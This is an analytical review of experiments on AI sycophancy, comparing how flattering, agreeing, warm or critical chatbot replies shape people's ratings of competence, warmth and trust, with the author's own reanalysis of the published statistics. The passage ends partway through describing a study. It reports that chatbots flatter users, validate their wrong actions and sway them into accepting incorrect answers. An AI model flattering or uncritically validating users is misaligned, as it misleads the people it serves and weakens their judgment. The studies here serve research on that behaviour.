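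The social presence pathway resembles a halo effect, since compliments made the chatbot seem both more like company and more expert. But Sun and Wang randomly assigned only the chatbot's tone, not how much social presence people felt. Participants who liked the chatbot for any reason may have rated it highly on both presence and expertise, and this general good impression could have created the apparent pathway.

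The experiment also did not fully separate stance from tone. The complimentary chatbot's suggested phrases included "You're absolutely right!", which expresses both agreement and approval. When the chatbot adapted, it changed the facts it presented as well as the side it took. Sun and Wang acknowledge that their neutral chatbot was also more formal, so formality could explain part of the apparent effect of compliments.

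A bigger problem is that people barely noticed the difference in tone. They rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 on a set of words including "warm", "friendly" and "complimentary", and the neutral one 4.81. Sun and Wang report the gap as significant, though their standard errors suggest it could easily be due to chance. The gap is certainly too small to use as the denominator of a transfer ratio.

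### What readers notice

In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the main ways of measuring AI sycophancy and found that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive it. Jean Rehani and colleagues developed *The Social Sycophancy Scale* to measure this perception in conversations where no answer is known to be correct.

Rehani and colleagues drew nine themes, including deference, hedging, flattery and inauthenticity, from dictionary definitions and earlier research. They wrote 30 statements to cover these themes. Across three samples, 877 people each read a conversation between a chatbot and somebody else, then rated how much they agreed with statements about the chatbot. The researchers used factor analysis to find groups of statements that people tended to answer alike. They cut the list to 16 statements after the first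 sample and to eight after the second, and used the third to check the result.

The eight statements form three groups, or facets:

- **Uncritical agreement:** the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint and did not disagree or question the user's assumptions.
- **Obsequiousness:** it flattered excessively, seemed eager to please and tried to get into the user's good graces.
- **Excitement:** it was enthusiastic about the conversation and seemed excited to engage with the user.

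Statements about sincerity and naturalness were dropped because they caused statistical problems and did not fit consistently with the rest. The finished scale therefore leaves out insincerity, which two of the five dictionaries included in their definitions of sycophancy and which Sun and Wang's authenticity questions covered.

People in the second and third samples read conversations in which the chatbot was instructed either to flatter or to challenge the user. In the second sample, the flattering chatbots scored far higher on uncritical agreement (d = 2.17) and obsequiousness (d = 1.85), but only moderately higher on excitement (d = 0.46). The challenging chatbots still averaged 3.5 out of 5 for excitement, so readers evidently thought an AI could disagree without being lifeless.

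The three facets also had different relationships with other ratings of the chatbot. The table gives the correlations in the second and third samples.

| Facet | Empathy | Trust | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 |
| Excitement | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 |

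People who found a chatbot excited also tended to find it empathetic, trustworthy and informative. Rehani and colleagues take this to mean that people welcome engagement. Enthusiasm also gives people no particular reason to doubt the advice, since an AI can be excited about a plan to open a café and still object to the rent. But a halo effect may be partly responsible, because empathy had the strongest correlation with excitement of the three, and there is no obvious reason why a more excited chatbot would be more informative.

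Readers trusted a chatbot less and rated its information lower when they found it more obsequious. All three statements used to measure obsequiousness describe a chatbot that tries too hard to be liked, which is a reason to discount what it says. The wording probably contributes too, because anyone who calls flattery "excessive" is already criticizing it. Readers who distrusted a chatbot for some other reason could also have interpreted its politeness as fawning.

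Uncritical agreement was associated with empathy but had almost no relationship with trust or quality. Rehani and colleagues explain that agreement can be appropriate or inappropriate, so it can make a chatbot seem warm without showing whether the chatbot is any good. For example, agreeing with the woman would be appropriate if her plan were sensible.

A correlation near zero can also conceal two opposite relationships. Readers who saw more agreement tended to see more obsequiousness as well (0.61 in the second sample), and obsequiousness went with distrust. We can estimate how agreement relates to trust among readers who saw the same amount of obsequiousness by calculating a partial correlation from the published figures:

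(−0.01 − 0.61 × −0.26) ÷ √((1 − 0.61²) × (1 − 0.26²)) ≈ 0.19

The same calculation gives 0.23 for the third sample. When a chatbot agreed without fawning, readers apparently trusted it slightly more. Sun and Wang's results for the neutral chatbot are consistent with this, although a correlation can't show that agreement caused the trust.

Rehani and colleagues' participants were also reading other people's conversations. The researchers suggest that people may notice sycophancy less when it is directed at them, since those who think they are right will find agreement appropriate. If so, people using a flattering chatbot themselves would find it less obsequious than these readers did, and would distrust it less.

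### Why a study should change one thing at a time

The same model can look good or bad depending on which kind of sycophancy a test measures. Ye and colleagues compare two tests. SycEval, which measures whether models give in when users dispute a fact, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT, which measures behaviour such as validating users and accepting their account of a situation, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. Both rankings can be correct because a model can give in on facts and still offer users little validation.

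Experiments on ratings have the same problem. Sun and Wang's neutral, balanced chatbot scored 3.71 for authenticity. Compliments alone raised the score to 4.03 and adapting alone raised it to 4.09, but both together lowered it to 3.55. If Sun and Wang had compared only the neutral, balanced chatbot with the complimentary, adapting one, they would have concluded that sycophancy makes little difference to how authentic a chatbot seems.

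Many experiments change an AI's stance and tone together. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), for example, instructed its most sycophantic AI to prioritise both agreement and validation. If people rate such an AI as more competent than an objective one, they may be responding to its agreement, its validation or the combination. A larger sample would make the estimated difference more precise but wouldn't show which of these caused it.

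Researchers can separate the effects of sycophancy and friendly tone by varying them independently, as Sun and Wang did, or by holding tone fixed, as Ibrahim and colleagues tried to do. But the same tone instructions don't guarantee the same tone, because a model may use warmer words when it has to affirm someone. Cheng and colleagues tested friendly style as well as sycophancy, which helps to tell the two apart.

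It may also be possible to adjust a single behaviour inside the model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activity for replies that showed a behaviour with its activity for replies that didn't. They then added the average difference to the model's activity as it produced new replies. In one version of the open model Qwen3, doing this for agreement with false claims changed that agreement by about 17 percentage points on average, while praise and agreement with true claims changed by about 1 point at most. The behaviours were less separable in a Llama model, where increasing praise by 39 points changed another behaviour by 8. These tests used arithmetic and simple facts, so the method might not work as well for advice about a café.

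Whichever method researchers use, they need to check which properties of the replies changed. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) uses a language model to score replies for agreement and flattery separately, but language models may not tell such properties apart as well as people do. When Rehani and colleagues had GPT-4 apply their scale to the full set of conversations, it gave the flattering chatbots 4.92 for excitement and the challenging ones 2.76. Human readers in the second sample, who saw a selection of those conversations, gave them 3.93 and 3.51. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 would conclude that the challenging chatbots were much less enthusiastic, although people saw only a small difference.

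## Ratings from critical to flattering AI

Comparing only a flattering AI with a critical one doesn't show how people rate replies in between. Yu and Rau compared five kinds of reply, from critical to extravagantly flattering, and people gave the highest ratings to those around the middle. In two other teams' studies, participants gave higher ratings to an AI that took their side, which seems to differ from Yu and Rau's result. The results may well be compatible, but none of the three teams tested whether they are.

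### Five kinds of reply

Yu and Rau defined each level by its tone and by its position on the user's view.

| Level | Tone | Position on the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Corrective, challenging | Questions or criticises it |
| Neutral | Objective, impersonal | Neither supports nor opposes it |
| Affirmative | Polite, supportive, mildly warm | Supports it to a limited extent |
| Sycophantic | Strongly approving, full of praise | Sides with the user and reinforces it |
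| Hyper-sycophantic | Effusive, flattering, deferential | Endorses it fully and glorifies it |

The affirmative AI might tell the woman with the café plan that wanting a change makes sense, and that she should find out the rent before she resigns. The sycophantic AI would say she is right and her brother is wrong. The hyper-sycophantic AI would add that people like her brother have always doubted visionaries.

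Yu and Rau's own scenarios described conflicts at work or in private life. Some conflicts were about a task, such as a disagreement over a decision or procedure, and others were about a relationship, such as hurt feelings or a lack of respect. Participants also answered a question about each scenario, and Yu and Rau dropped roughly one in ten responses because people failed these questions or paid too little attention.

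After each reply, participants rated the AI's warmth and competence, and how trustworthy, honest and reliable it seemed. They also rated six statements about sycophancy, such as "This AI assistant is just telling me what I wanted to hear". Sycophancy ratings rose from critical to hyper-sycophantic replies. The jump between affirmative and sycophantic replies was especially large, so people could evidently tell support from flattery.

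Each participant rated several replies, so people could compare a flattering reply with the more balanced ones they had already read. The degrees of freedom in Yu and Rau's tests, which depend on the number of ratings, exactly match ten ratings from each of the 1,003 people, two at each level.

### Ratings that rise and then fall

Competence and trust ratings rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell for sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic ones, a pattern researchers call an inverted U. The fall was clearest in conflicts at work or about tasks, and milder in some personal conflicts about relationships.

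People found the critical AI the least warm and the affirmative AI the warmest. More flattery than that usually made the AI seem less warm, except in personal conflicts about relationships, where warmth ratings rose again for hyper-sycophantic replies. Yu and Rau suggest that people who have been hurt may take even extreme validation as emotional support from an outsider.

In the exception, Yu and Rau report no matching rise in competence. Elsewhere, warmth and competence ratings rose and fell together, as they would under a halo effect, but also as they would if the affirmative replies were simply the best ones. Yu and Rau describe those replies as supporting the user while keeping some balance and analysis. A reply that glorifies the user has little room for either, so participants who rated the most flattering AI as less competent may have been right.

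Yu and Rau used F statistics to test whether the average ratings differed between levels. An F near 1 means the averages differ about as much as they would by chance, and all of their F values were far higher. They show the averages in a chart without printing the numbers, but we can use F to estimate how far apart the highest-rated and lowest-rated levels were.

| Rating | F | Estimated gap between highest and lowest level |
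|---|---|---|
| Perceived sycophancy | 749 | 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations |
| Warmth | 142 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Trust | 61 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Competence | 52 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The estimates assume ten ratings per person. They are ranges because we can't tell from F where the other three levels fell. The standard deviation here doesn't include differences in how high people rate overall, so an ordinary Cohen's d would be smaller.

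Participants noticed very large differences in sycophancy but changed their competence ratings only modestly, and flattery did not make them think the AI was useless. The inverted U for competence is therefore shallow, at least when we average over the different kinds of conflict.

A high F shows only that the five averages are not all equal, which would also be true if competence ratings rose at every level. To demonstrate an inverted U, Yu and Rau would have to show separately that ratings rise on one side of the peak and fall on the other. They describe both changes but report only the overall test. But with about 2,000 ratings at each level, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.06 standard deviations between two levels, so any rise or fall large enough to matter is unlikely to be due to chance.

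This result could still depend on the particular replies people read. Gemini wrote them, and a clumsy sycophantic reply would lower the ratings however many people saw it. The questionnaire may also have contributed. Someone who rated ten replies also answered sixty questions about sycophancy, including whether the AI was siding with them just to please them, which could have made them suspicious of compliments.

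Yu and Rau also acknowledge that prepared replies may not capture how sycophancy develops over a conversation, and that they didn't control how serious the conflicts were.

Ten recent models replied to 20 real conflicts, then rated all the replies on the same six statements to measure how sycophantic ordinary chatbots are. Most average ratings were low to moderate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 each averaged a little over 4.3, just above the midpoint of a 7-point scale. These numbers are rough because language models don't rate sycophancy quite as people do, but they suggest that people seldom get hyper-sycophantic replies unless they ask for them.

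### Approval against disapproval

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In each one, they compared an AI that approved of what the user had done with an AI that disapproved.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined that they had written a post on a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, a man tells his parents at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage, and the sister-in-law finds out and cries. The forum had decided that each post's author was in the wrong, while GPT-4o had said the opposite. Participants read either GPT-4o's approving reply or a version rewritten to agree with the forum. The second experiment, with 801 people, used the same kind of replies but told some participants that a human had written them.

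In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. Cheng and colleagues instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Both versions had to be polite and empathic.

Participants then rated performance trust and moral trust on scales from 0 to 7. Performance trust is close to competence, and combines how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the AI seems. Moral trust is close to warmth, but it covers honesty and integrity more than friendliness, so a friendly but insincere AI could score well on a warmth scale and badly on this one. Its six items cover whether the AI seems moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it seems to have integrity and goodwill.

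Approval raised both kinds of trust in all three experiments. The table shows the increases in points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | Performance trust | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, neutral wording | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) |
| Imagined conflict, AI or human named as the source | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | 0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |

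The gains were moderate, and the two kinds of trust rose by similar amounts. People did not seem to think the approving AI was nice but unintelligent. They also rated its replies higher in quality and said they would be more likely to use it again.

Approval had a larger effect on how people saw themselves. In the live chat, it raised their sense of being in the right by about 1 point on a 7-point scale and lowered their willingness to apologise or make amends by about half a point. The approving AI mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the disapproving AI mentioned it much more often. If participants had judged capability by how fully the AI considered the conflict, they should have rated the disapproving AI as more capable.

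In the second experiment, when Cheng and colleagues told participants that a human rather than an AI had written the reply, moral trust rose by 1.09 points, about twice the 0.56-point rise in performance trust. The replies were identical, so participants were judging the supposed author's intentions and abilities as well as the words.

None of the three experiments can show whether people rewarded approval or punished disapproval, because none had a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues left it out partly because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Some of the disapproving replies were also harsh, so an AI could look trustworthy by comparison without flattering anyone. For example, the reply to the man who announced the pregnancy called his actions "poorly thought out" and suggested that such insensitivity might be why his sister-in-law didn't feel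 close to his family.

### Approval in a friendly voice

In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied the wording by having GPT-4o rewrite every reply to sound like a close friend while keeping the content the same. The friendly replies opened with "Hey there", and one of the disapproving ones ended with "I'm here for you" and a heart.

The wording did not significantly affect whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. According to the *Science* article's summary, the effects of sycophancy, including on trust, persisted when the researchers controlled for style. This is true on average, but the effect on trust differed greatly between the two styles.

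Their regression includes an interaction between approval and style, so the increases of 0.47 and 0.61 in the table above apply only to neutral wording. We can calculate the differences for the other versions from the remaining coefficients. The next table shows how many points each version scored above the neutrally worded disapproving reply.

| Reply | Performance trust | Moral trust |
|---|---|---|
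| Disapproving, neutral wording | 0 | 0 |
| Disapproving, friendly wording | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Approving, neutral wording | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Approving, friendly wording | 0.25 | 0.39 |

With friendly wording, approval raised performance trust by only 0.09 points and did not raise moral trust. Averaged over both styles, the gains were 0.28 for performance trust and 0.30 for moral trust, nearly the same as the 0.27 and 0.29 that Cheng and colleagues report for the whole experiment.

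The interaction is clearer for moral trust than for performance trust. For moral trust, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.16 to −0.10, so it excludes zero, but for performance trust it runs from −0.84 to 0.07. (The *Science* article gives a slightly smaller interaction for moral trust than the earlier version of the paper, −0.57 instead of −0.63, which would hardly change the table.)

Friendliness therefore seems to have helped the disapproving AI but not the approving one, which it may even have harmed a little. Sun and Wang found something similar with self-driving cars, where agreement and compliments each made a chatbot seem more authentic but the combination did not. Suspicion of flattery would explain both results, but it fits the live chat less well, because people there trusted the AI more even though it was both empathic and approving. Perhaps people accept ordinary politeness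 from a machine and find it excessive only when the machine acts like a close friend.

The approving replies that earned the most trust did not sound like flattery. According to Stanford University (2026), the AIs rarely told users they were "right" and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language. In Yu and Rau's terms, such a reply takes a sycophantic AI's position in a neutral AI's tone. Their five levels don't include that combination, because each step towards the user's side also makes the tone warmer. Their participants may therefore have objected to the effusive tone rather than the agreement.

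### An AI that happens to agree

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) measured warmth and competence directly in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They recruited 1,000 people in the UK, who each filled in a personality questionnaire and gave their opinion on one of five topics, such as space exploration, research on animals or higher taxes for the rich. Each participant then discussed that topic for three to five minutes with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5. They randomly assigned the AI a side in the debate and either an extroverted or an introverted personality.

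The AI kept to its assigned side whatever the participant thought, so it agreed with people only by coincidence. The experiment is therefore a good test of agreement, though it doesn't imitate sycophancy well. If the arguments for space exploration are better than those against it, an AI that supports it should seem more competent to everyone, including people who oppose it.

The ratings depended on whether participants agreed with the AI. The more strongly people supported a proposal, the more competent they found the AI that argued for it (a correlation of 0.23) and the less competent they found the AI that argued against it (−0.20). Better arguments on one side can't explain both results. But an AI has to answer more objections from an opponent than from an ally, and it may have been less impressive when it did.

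Agreement also made the AI seem warmer, with a correlation of 0.26, and people trusted it more and were more satisfied with it. These effects are real but small. A correlation of 0.23 means people's opinions account for only about 5% of the variation in competence ratings. Competence averaged 3.86 out of 5, so many of the people who disagreed with the AI must still have thought it was capable.

Sharing the user's personality did not help the AI the way sharing their opinion did. Introverts and extroverts gave the extroverted AI similar ratings, but introverts rated the introverted AI as less warm and less competent than extroverts did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people prefer an AI that resembles them. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with an equally reserved AI. Sharing an opinion therefore seems to matter for some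 reason other than similarity in general.

Participants also rated the extroverted AI as warmer than the introverted one (3.42 vs. 3.03), but the difference in competence (3.90 vs. 3.82) was not statistically significant. The transfer ratio is about 0.2 (0.08 ÷ 0.39), and the true value could be zero. The comparison also doesn't isolate warmth, because an extroverted AI talks differently in other ways. The extroverted version also rated itself as more conscientious and open-minded on a personality questionnaire.

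People were poor judges of the AI's influence on them. They found the AI more persuasive when it agreed with them, but they changed their opinions more after talking to an AI that disagreed. Some of this difference in opinion change is unavoidable, because people have less reason to change their opinion when the AI already agrees with them. But few participants started at the end of the opinion scale, so most could still have become more convinced.

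### Fitting the results together

Competence ratings that rise and then fall as an AI becomes more flattering could produce all of these findings. Suppose that the average ratings on a 7-point scale were 4.6 for a critical AI, 5.0 for a neutral one, 5.1 for an affirmative one, 4.9 for a sycophantic one and 4.5 for a hyper-sycophantic one (these numbers are invented). A researcher who compared the sycophantic AI with the critical one would find that sycophancy raises competence ratings by 0.3 points. One who compared it with the affirmative AI would find that sycophancy lowers them by 0.2. One who compared it with the neutral AI would find a difference of only 0.1 and might conclude that sycophancy has no effect.

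Cheng and colleagues and Eder and colleagues both made the first kind of comparison, between agreement and opposition. Eder and colleagues' AI had no instruction to praise anyone, so it probably didn't flatter people enough for ratings to fall. Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to the third comparison by testing a sycophantic AI against a neutral one. People rated the two about equally good at giving practical advice, as they would if the two AIs were on opposite sides of the peak in ratings.

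The explanation works only if people rate a sycophantic AI above a critical one, as in the invented numbers. Yu and Rau report that the critical AI had the lowest warmth ratings, but they don't say which end of the scale had the lowest competence and trust ratings. If their sycophantic replies were rated below their critical ones on competence and trust, the curve would predict the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found.

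The other experiments are also hard to place on the curve. Cheng and colleagues checked that the approving AI in their live chat endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Yu and Rau's tests of ten models suggest that such models are moderately sycophantic, which would put the approving AI somewhere between affirmative and sycophantic. However, the two teams tested mostly different models and measured sycophancy differently. A single curve may also be too simple, because tone and position can vary separately. There may be one curve for agreement, which keeps rising as long as the AI sounds neutral, and another for praise, which soon falls.

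Differences between the methods could also explain the results without any curve. Yu and Rau's participants rated several replies and answered questions about flattery after each one, while participants in two of Cheng and colleagues' three experiments each read and rated a single reply. Sycophancy may reduce an AI's credibility mainly when people have something better to compare it with, or when a researcher has asked them to look for it. Yu and Rau's participants also read replies instead of having a conversation, but this probably doesn't explain the results, because approval still raised trust in those two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where participants only read replies too.

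An experiment could separate these explanations by having each person discuss their own conflicts with an AI at only one of the five levels, then rate its competence before flattery is mentioned. If people would rate the affirmative AI highest even without the comparisons and questions, it should still get higher competence ratings than the sycophantic one. If the comparisons and questions caused the drop in competence ratings, the ratings should level off or keep rising as the AI becomes more flattering.

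## Does warmth raise judged competence, or competence judged warmth?

Warmth and competence ratings usually rose and fell together in Yu and Rau's study, but the AI replies differed in tone, position and balance at once. A warmer tone might have made the AI seem more capable, or better advice might have made it seem kinder. To separate these explanations, Kadambi and colleagues tried to change an AI's warmth without changing its ability, and vice versa. They found that competence affected warmth ratings about twice as strongly as warmth affected competence ratings. Their prompts may have changed more than they intended, though. Other experiments that kept the AI's ability closer to constant found no clear effect of warmth on competence ratings.

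### Changing each trait separately

Kadambi and colleagues tested nine versions of their chatbot, combining three levels of warmth with three of competence. Each of the 58 participants in this part of the study discussed one topic with all nine versions. They interacted with each version twice and rated it after the second interaction.

The table shows how much average ratings changed on a 7-point scale. It also gives the transfer ratio from the trait the prompt targeted to the other trait.

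| Change in the prompt | Rated warmth | Rated competence | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, minimal to medium | +1.75 | +0.44 | 0.25 |
| Warmth, medium to maximal | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Warmth, minimal to maximal | +2.83 | +0.40 | 0.14 |
| Competence, minimal to medium | +1.12 | +2.47 | 0.45 |
| Competence, medium to maximal | −0.25 | +0.50 | −0.51 |
| Competence, minimal to maximal | +0.86 | +2.97 | 0.29 |

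Over the full range, each trait significantly raised the rating of the other, but competence raised judged warmth more (by 0.86 points) than warmth raised judged competence (by 0.40). Judging by the standard errors, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the two effects were equal.

Both effects come entirely from the step between minimal and medium. When the chatbot went from medium to maximal warmth, people rated it more than a point warmer and no more competent. (The ratio of −0.51 for the last step in competence means little, because the fall in warmth could easily be chance.)

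The medium version scored roughly 4.3 for warmth, close to the middle of the scale, so it can serve as a neutral chatbot. On that reading, coldness lowered the competence rating but extra warmth did not raise it, which is a horn effect rather than a halo effect. Most chatbots are already fairly friendly, and flattery adds more warmth. If this result holds generally, a chatbot that greets the woman with the café plan politely won't seem more competent if it gushes.

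Competence also added far more to trust than warmth did (2.31 points against 0.60), and the gap was even wider for how useful people found the replies (3.02 against 0.53). Some of the 0.60 may itself come from the higher competence rating. If trust depended only on the two ratings, and in a straight line, the averages would imply:

change in trust = 0.11 × change in rated warmth + 0.75 × change in rated competence

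For the warmth prompts, this gives 0.11 × 2.83 ≈ 0.3 points through warmth and 0.75 × 0.40 ≈ 0.3 through competence. So about half of warmth's effect on trust could have come from making the chatbot seem more competent. By the same formula, only about 0.1 of the 2.31 points that competence added came from making the chatbot seem warmer. The formula is a simplification, since trust surely depends on other things too, but it shows that even a small effect on competence ratings can matter.

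Kadambi and colleagues also suggest that very friendly but incompetent versions seemed less human-like and more frustrating, and they link this to concerns about sycophancy. There is little support for this in their statistics, because warmth reduced frustration on average and its effect on human-likeness did not differ significantly between competence levels.

### What else the prompts changed

These results show a halo or horn effect only if the prompts changed one trait without giving people real evidence about the other. That is doubtful because a live model wrote every reply, and Kadambi and colleagues say their instructions covered the replies' content as well as their tone.

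A prompt for low competence could easily have made the chatbot curt. If the woman asked about her café and got the reply "It could work. Just see how it goes," she might decide that the chatbot was both ignorant and uninterested in her. Her ratings of its competence and warmth would then both fall, each for a separate reason. The appendix includes the general prompt, which limits replies to eight sentences, but not the instructions for each level. Kadambi and colleagues also don't report how long the replies were, so we can't tell from the paper whether the incompetent versions were curt.

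Other ratings suggest that people had reason to find the incompetent versions cold. From minimal to maximal competence, ratings of how well the chatbot could take the user's perspective or understand their intent rose by about 1 point, and ratings of how much it shared their feelings rose by 0.45. Someone who keeps missing the point of a question does seem less caring, so it is hard to call the lower warmth ratings a bias.

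The warmth prompts have a similar problem. They define warmth to include trustworthiness and kindness, and a model told to show as little of these as possible may also give less help. People would then be right to rate it as less competent.

In the other half of the study, another 57 people talked to versions of the chatbot that differed in affective empathy (sharing the user's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding the user's point of view). The general prompt for these versions included an instruction to answer the user's questions directly with relevant sentences, which the general prompt for the warmth and competence versions lacked.

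Raising affective empathy from minimal to maximal made the chatbot seem 1.31 points warmer, but its competence rating fell by 0.25 points. The fall could be due to chance, but any increase is likely to be very small. Affective empathy also had no significant effect on trust. Cognitive empathy raised both ratings, competence by 0.80 points and warmth by 0.32.

So when the prompt required relevant answers, a large gain in rated warmth brought no gain in rated competence. This makes it more likely, but doesn't prove, that the least warm versions in the main comparison really were less helpful. Different people took part, and sharing someone's feelings is only one way to be warm. Some participants may also have thought it inappropriate for a chatbot to claim feelings about their biology homework.

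### A chatbot with bad manners

Becker, Ahrens and colleagues (2025) found in *Robots with Attitudes* that people judged an agreeable chatbot more intelligent than a non-agreeable one. In their preliminary study, 66 people each read one of two conversations in which a chatbot asked questions to guess the word a person was thinking of. The chatbot used Vicuna, an open language model, which the researchers gave an agreeable personality in one conversation and a non-agreeable one in the other.

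Readers rated the agreeable chatbot 0.47 for intelligence and the non-agreeable one 0.25, on a slider where 0 is neutral. They also rated the agreeable chatbot as more conscientious (5.50 against 4.33) and more emotionally stable (5.39 against 3.33). The effect size (d) was about 0.5 for intelligence and 2.2 for agreeableness, so the effect on intelligence was roughly a quarter as large.

The prompts changed more than agreeableness, however. The agreeable chatbot politely asked questions that helped it find the word, while the non-agreeable one made snarky comments and showed little interest in the game. Both guessed correctly in the end, but the non-agreeable chatbot's lack of interest gave people a reason to doubt its ability as well as its manners. Becker and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the uncooperative chatbot seemed not to understand the aim of the task. Each personality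 also appeared in only one conversation, so an accidental difference between the two texts could have affected the ratings.

Their main study controlled ability much better. In the laboratory, 63 people played a drawing game with a humanoid robot that had one of the two personalities. Participants had 30 seconds to draw an object on a touchscreen while the robot tried to guess it. A separate image-recognition program supplied the guesses for both personalities, and they did about equally well. The agreeable robot made 6.6 correct guesses out of 12, and the other made 6.4.

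People still liked the agreeable robot much more (3.80 against 2.48), and they found it safer, more agreeable and more emotionally stable. But Becker and colleagues report no significant difference in how intelligent people rated the two robots. The difference in conscientiousness also disappeared.

The lack of a detected difference in intelligence ratings is only weak evidence that there is none. Even if the true effect were as large as in the preliminary study, an experiment of this size would have detected it only a little over half the time. The result for conscientiousness is more informative, because the same experiment would have detected a difference as large as the preliminary study's about 95% of the time.

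One explanation is that people in the laboratory could see how well the robot did its job, while people reading a conversation had to rely more on its manner, which would fit a weak halo effect. But talking to a robot differs from reading a transcript in many other ways, and the participants may have taken the rudeness as a joke.

Ability and warmth were also correlated in the drawing game, where people whose robot guessed more drawings correctly tended to rate it as more agreeable. Becker and colleagues suggest that an agreeable robot may encourage people to perform better, but the agreeable and non-agreeable groups had nearly the same scores, so better guessing could just as well have made the robot seem more agreeable. Even that might not be a halo effect, because the robots reacted to their own guesses. After a wrong guess, the non-agreeable robot put its hands to its face and looked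 angry, and the agreeable one frowned, so a robot that guessed well was more pleasant company whatever its personality.

### Warm thoughts and ordinary advice

Many chatbots now display a short text about their "thinking" before they reply. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) made a chatbot seem warmer by changing this text, but used the same prompt to generate the advice that followed.

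In the experiment, 234 Americans told a chatbot based on GPT-4o about a habit they wanted to improve and, separately, about a situation that had brought up a difficult feeling. Some first saw a statement, displayed for five seconds, that the chatbot aimed to be empathetic and validating. Others saw one that it aimed to rely on expert knowledge, and the rest saw no statement. Everyone then received a brief suggestion and rated the chatbot on 7-point scales.

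| Displayed "thinking" | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 4.71 | 5.29 |
| Expertise | 4.22 | 5.58 |
| None | 4.01 | 5.19 |

Compared with no thinking, the emotional statement raised warmth by 0.70 points and competence by 0.10. Only the rise in warmth was significant. The transfer ratio is 0.14, the same as for the full range of warmth in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, but the match is probably a coincidence. Judging by the spread of the ratings, the true change in competence could range from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.5. Competence therefore probably doesn't rise as much as warmth does, but a modest halo remains possible.

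This is a better test of the halo effect than a prompt that makes the whole chatbot cold or rude. An intention to be kind should be only weak evidence that a suggestion for getting to bed earlier is good. The advice varied because people described different problems, but nothing in the design should have made it better in one group than in another.

However, one participant who liked the advice complained that the "thinking" text had led them to expect something more empathetic and personalised. Others found the emotional statements patronising or inauthentic. Such disappointment could have cancelled out a small halo effect. The thinking condition also differed from the no-thinking condition by a five-second pause, which some people took as a sign of careful consideration, so the kind words may not account for the whole rise in warmth ratings.

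The statement about expertise didn't significantly raise the competence rating either, but it did raise a combined score for understanding and trust from about 62 to 72 out of 100. The emotional statement raised that score only to 65, which wasn't a significant increase. As with Kadambi and colleagues' chatbot, signs of competence raised trust more than signs of warmth did. Here, though, the chatbot only said it had expertise, and its advice came from the same prompt as the advice other participants received.

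### Higher ratings and greater acceptance

People's opinion of an AI can differ from their willingness to accept its answers. Two experiments from the same research team changed a chatbot's style and recorded what people decided.

In one of them, *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were correct and three were wrong, and participants could look things up elsewhere. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror.

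The style manipulation was close to ideal. The researchers wrote neutral answers with a language model, then had it rewrite them in a warm style, so both versions gave the same answer. The warm versions opened with "Amazing question!", contained emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78.

The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would choose the chatbot's answer when it was wrong (p = 0.03) and multiplied them by about 1.9 when it was right (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads people to rely on the chatbot by increasing agreement with incorrect answers. However, the two estimated effects are almost the same size, so the fact that only one is statistically significant is no evidence that warmth works differently on wrong answers. The simplest reading is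 that warmth may make people a little more likely to accept any answer, though this is uncertain because the effect across all six questions was not significant (p = 0.077).

Warmth did not significantly change how often people checked other sources or how many questions they got right. Each question had three wrong options, so people could reject the chatbot's wrong answer and still get the question wrong.

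Participants did not rate the chatbot's competence, so these results can't show whether there was a halo effect. The closest measure was how difficult they thought each item was for the chatbot. Warmth still predicted agreement with wrong answers when the analysis held these ratings constant. If warmth did make people more accepting, it probably wasn't only because they thought the chatbot was better able to answer. They may have felt it was slightly rude to disagree, or been in a better mood and less inclined to argue.

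The team found no effect of warmth on decisions in its other experiment. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the UK to imagine a city that needed flood barriers. Participants read that experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and decided whether to approve the sum. They decided again after talking to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

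The assistant used the same arguments in every version. In the warm versions it also greeted people, praised their questions and added emojis. In half of the warm and half of the neutral versions, it explained its points with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

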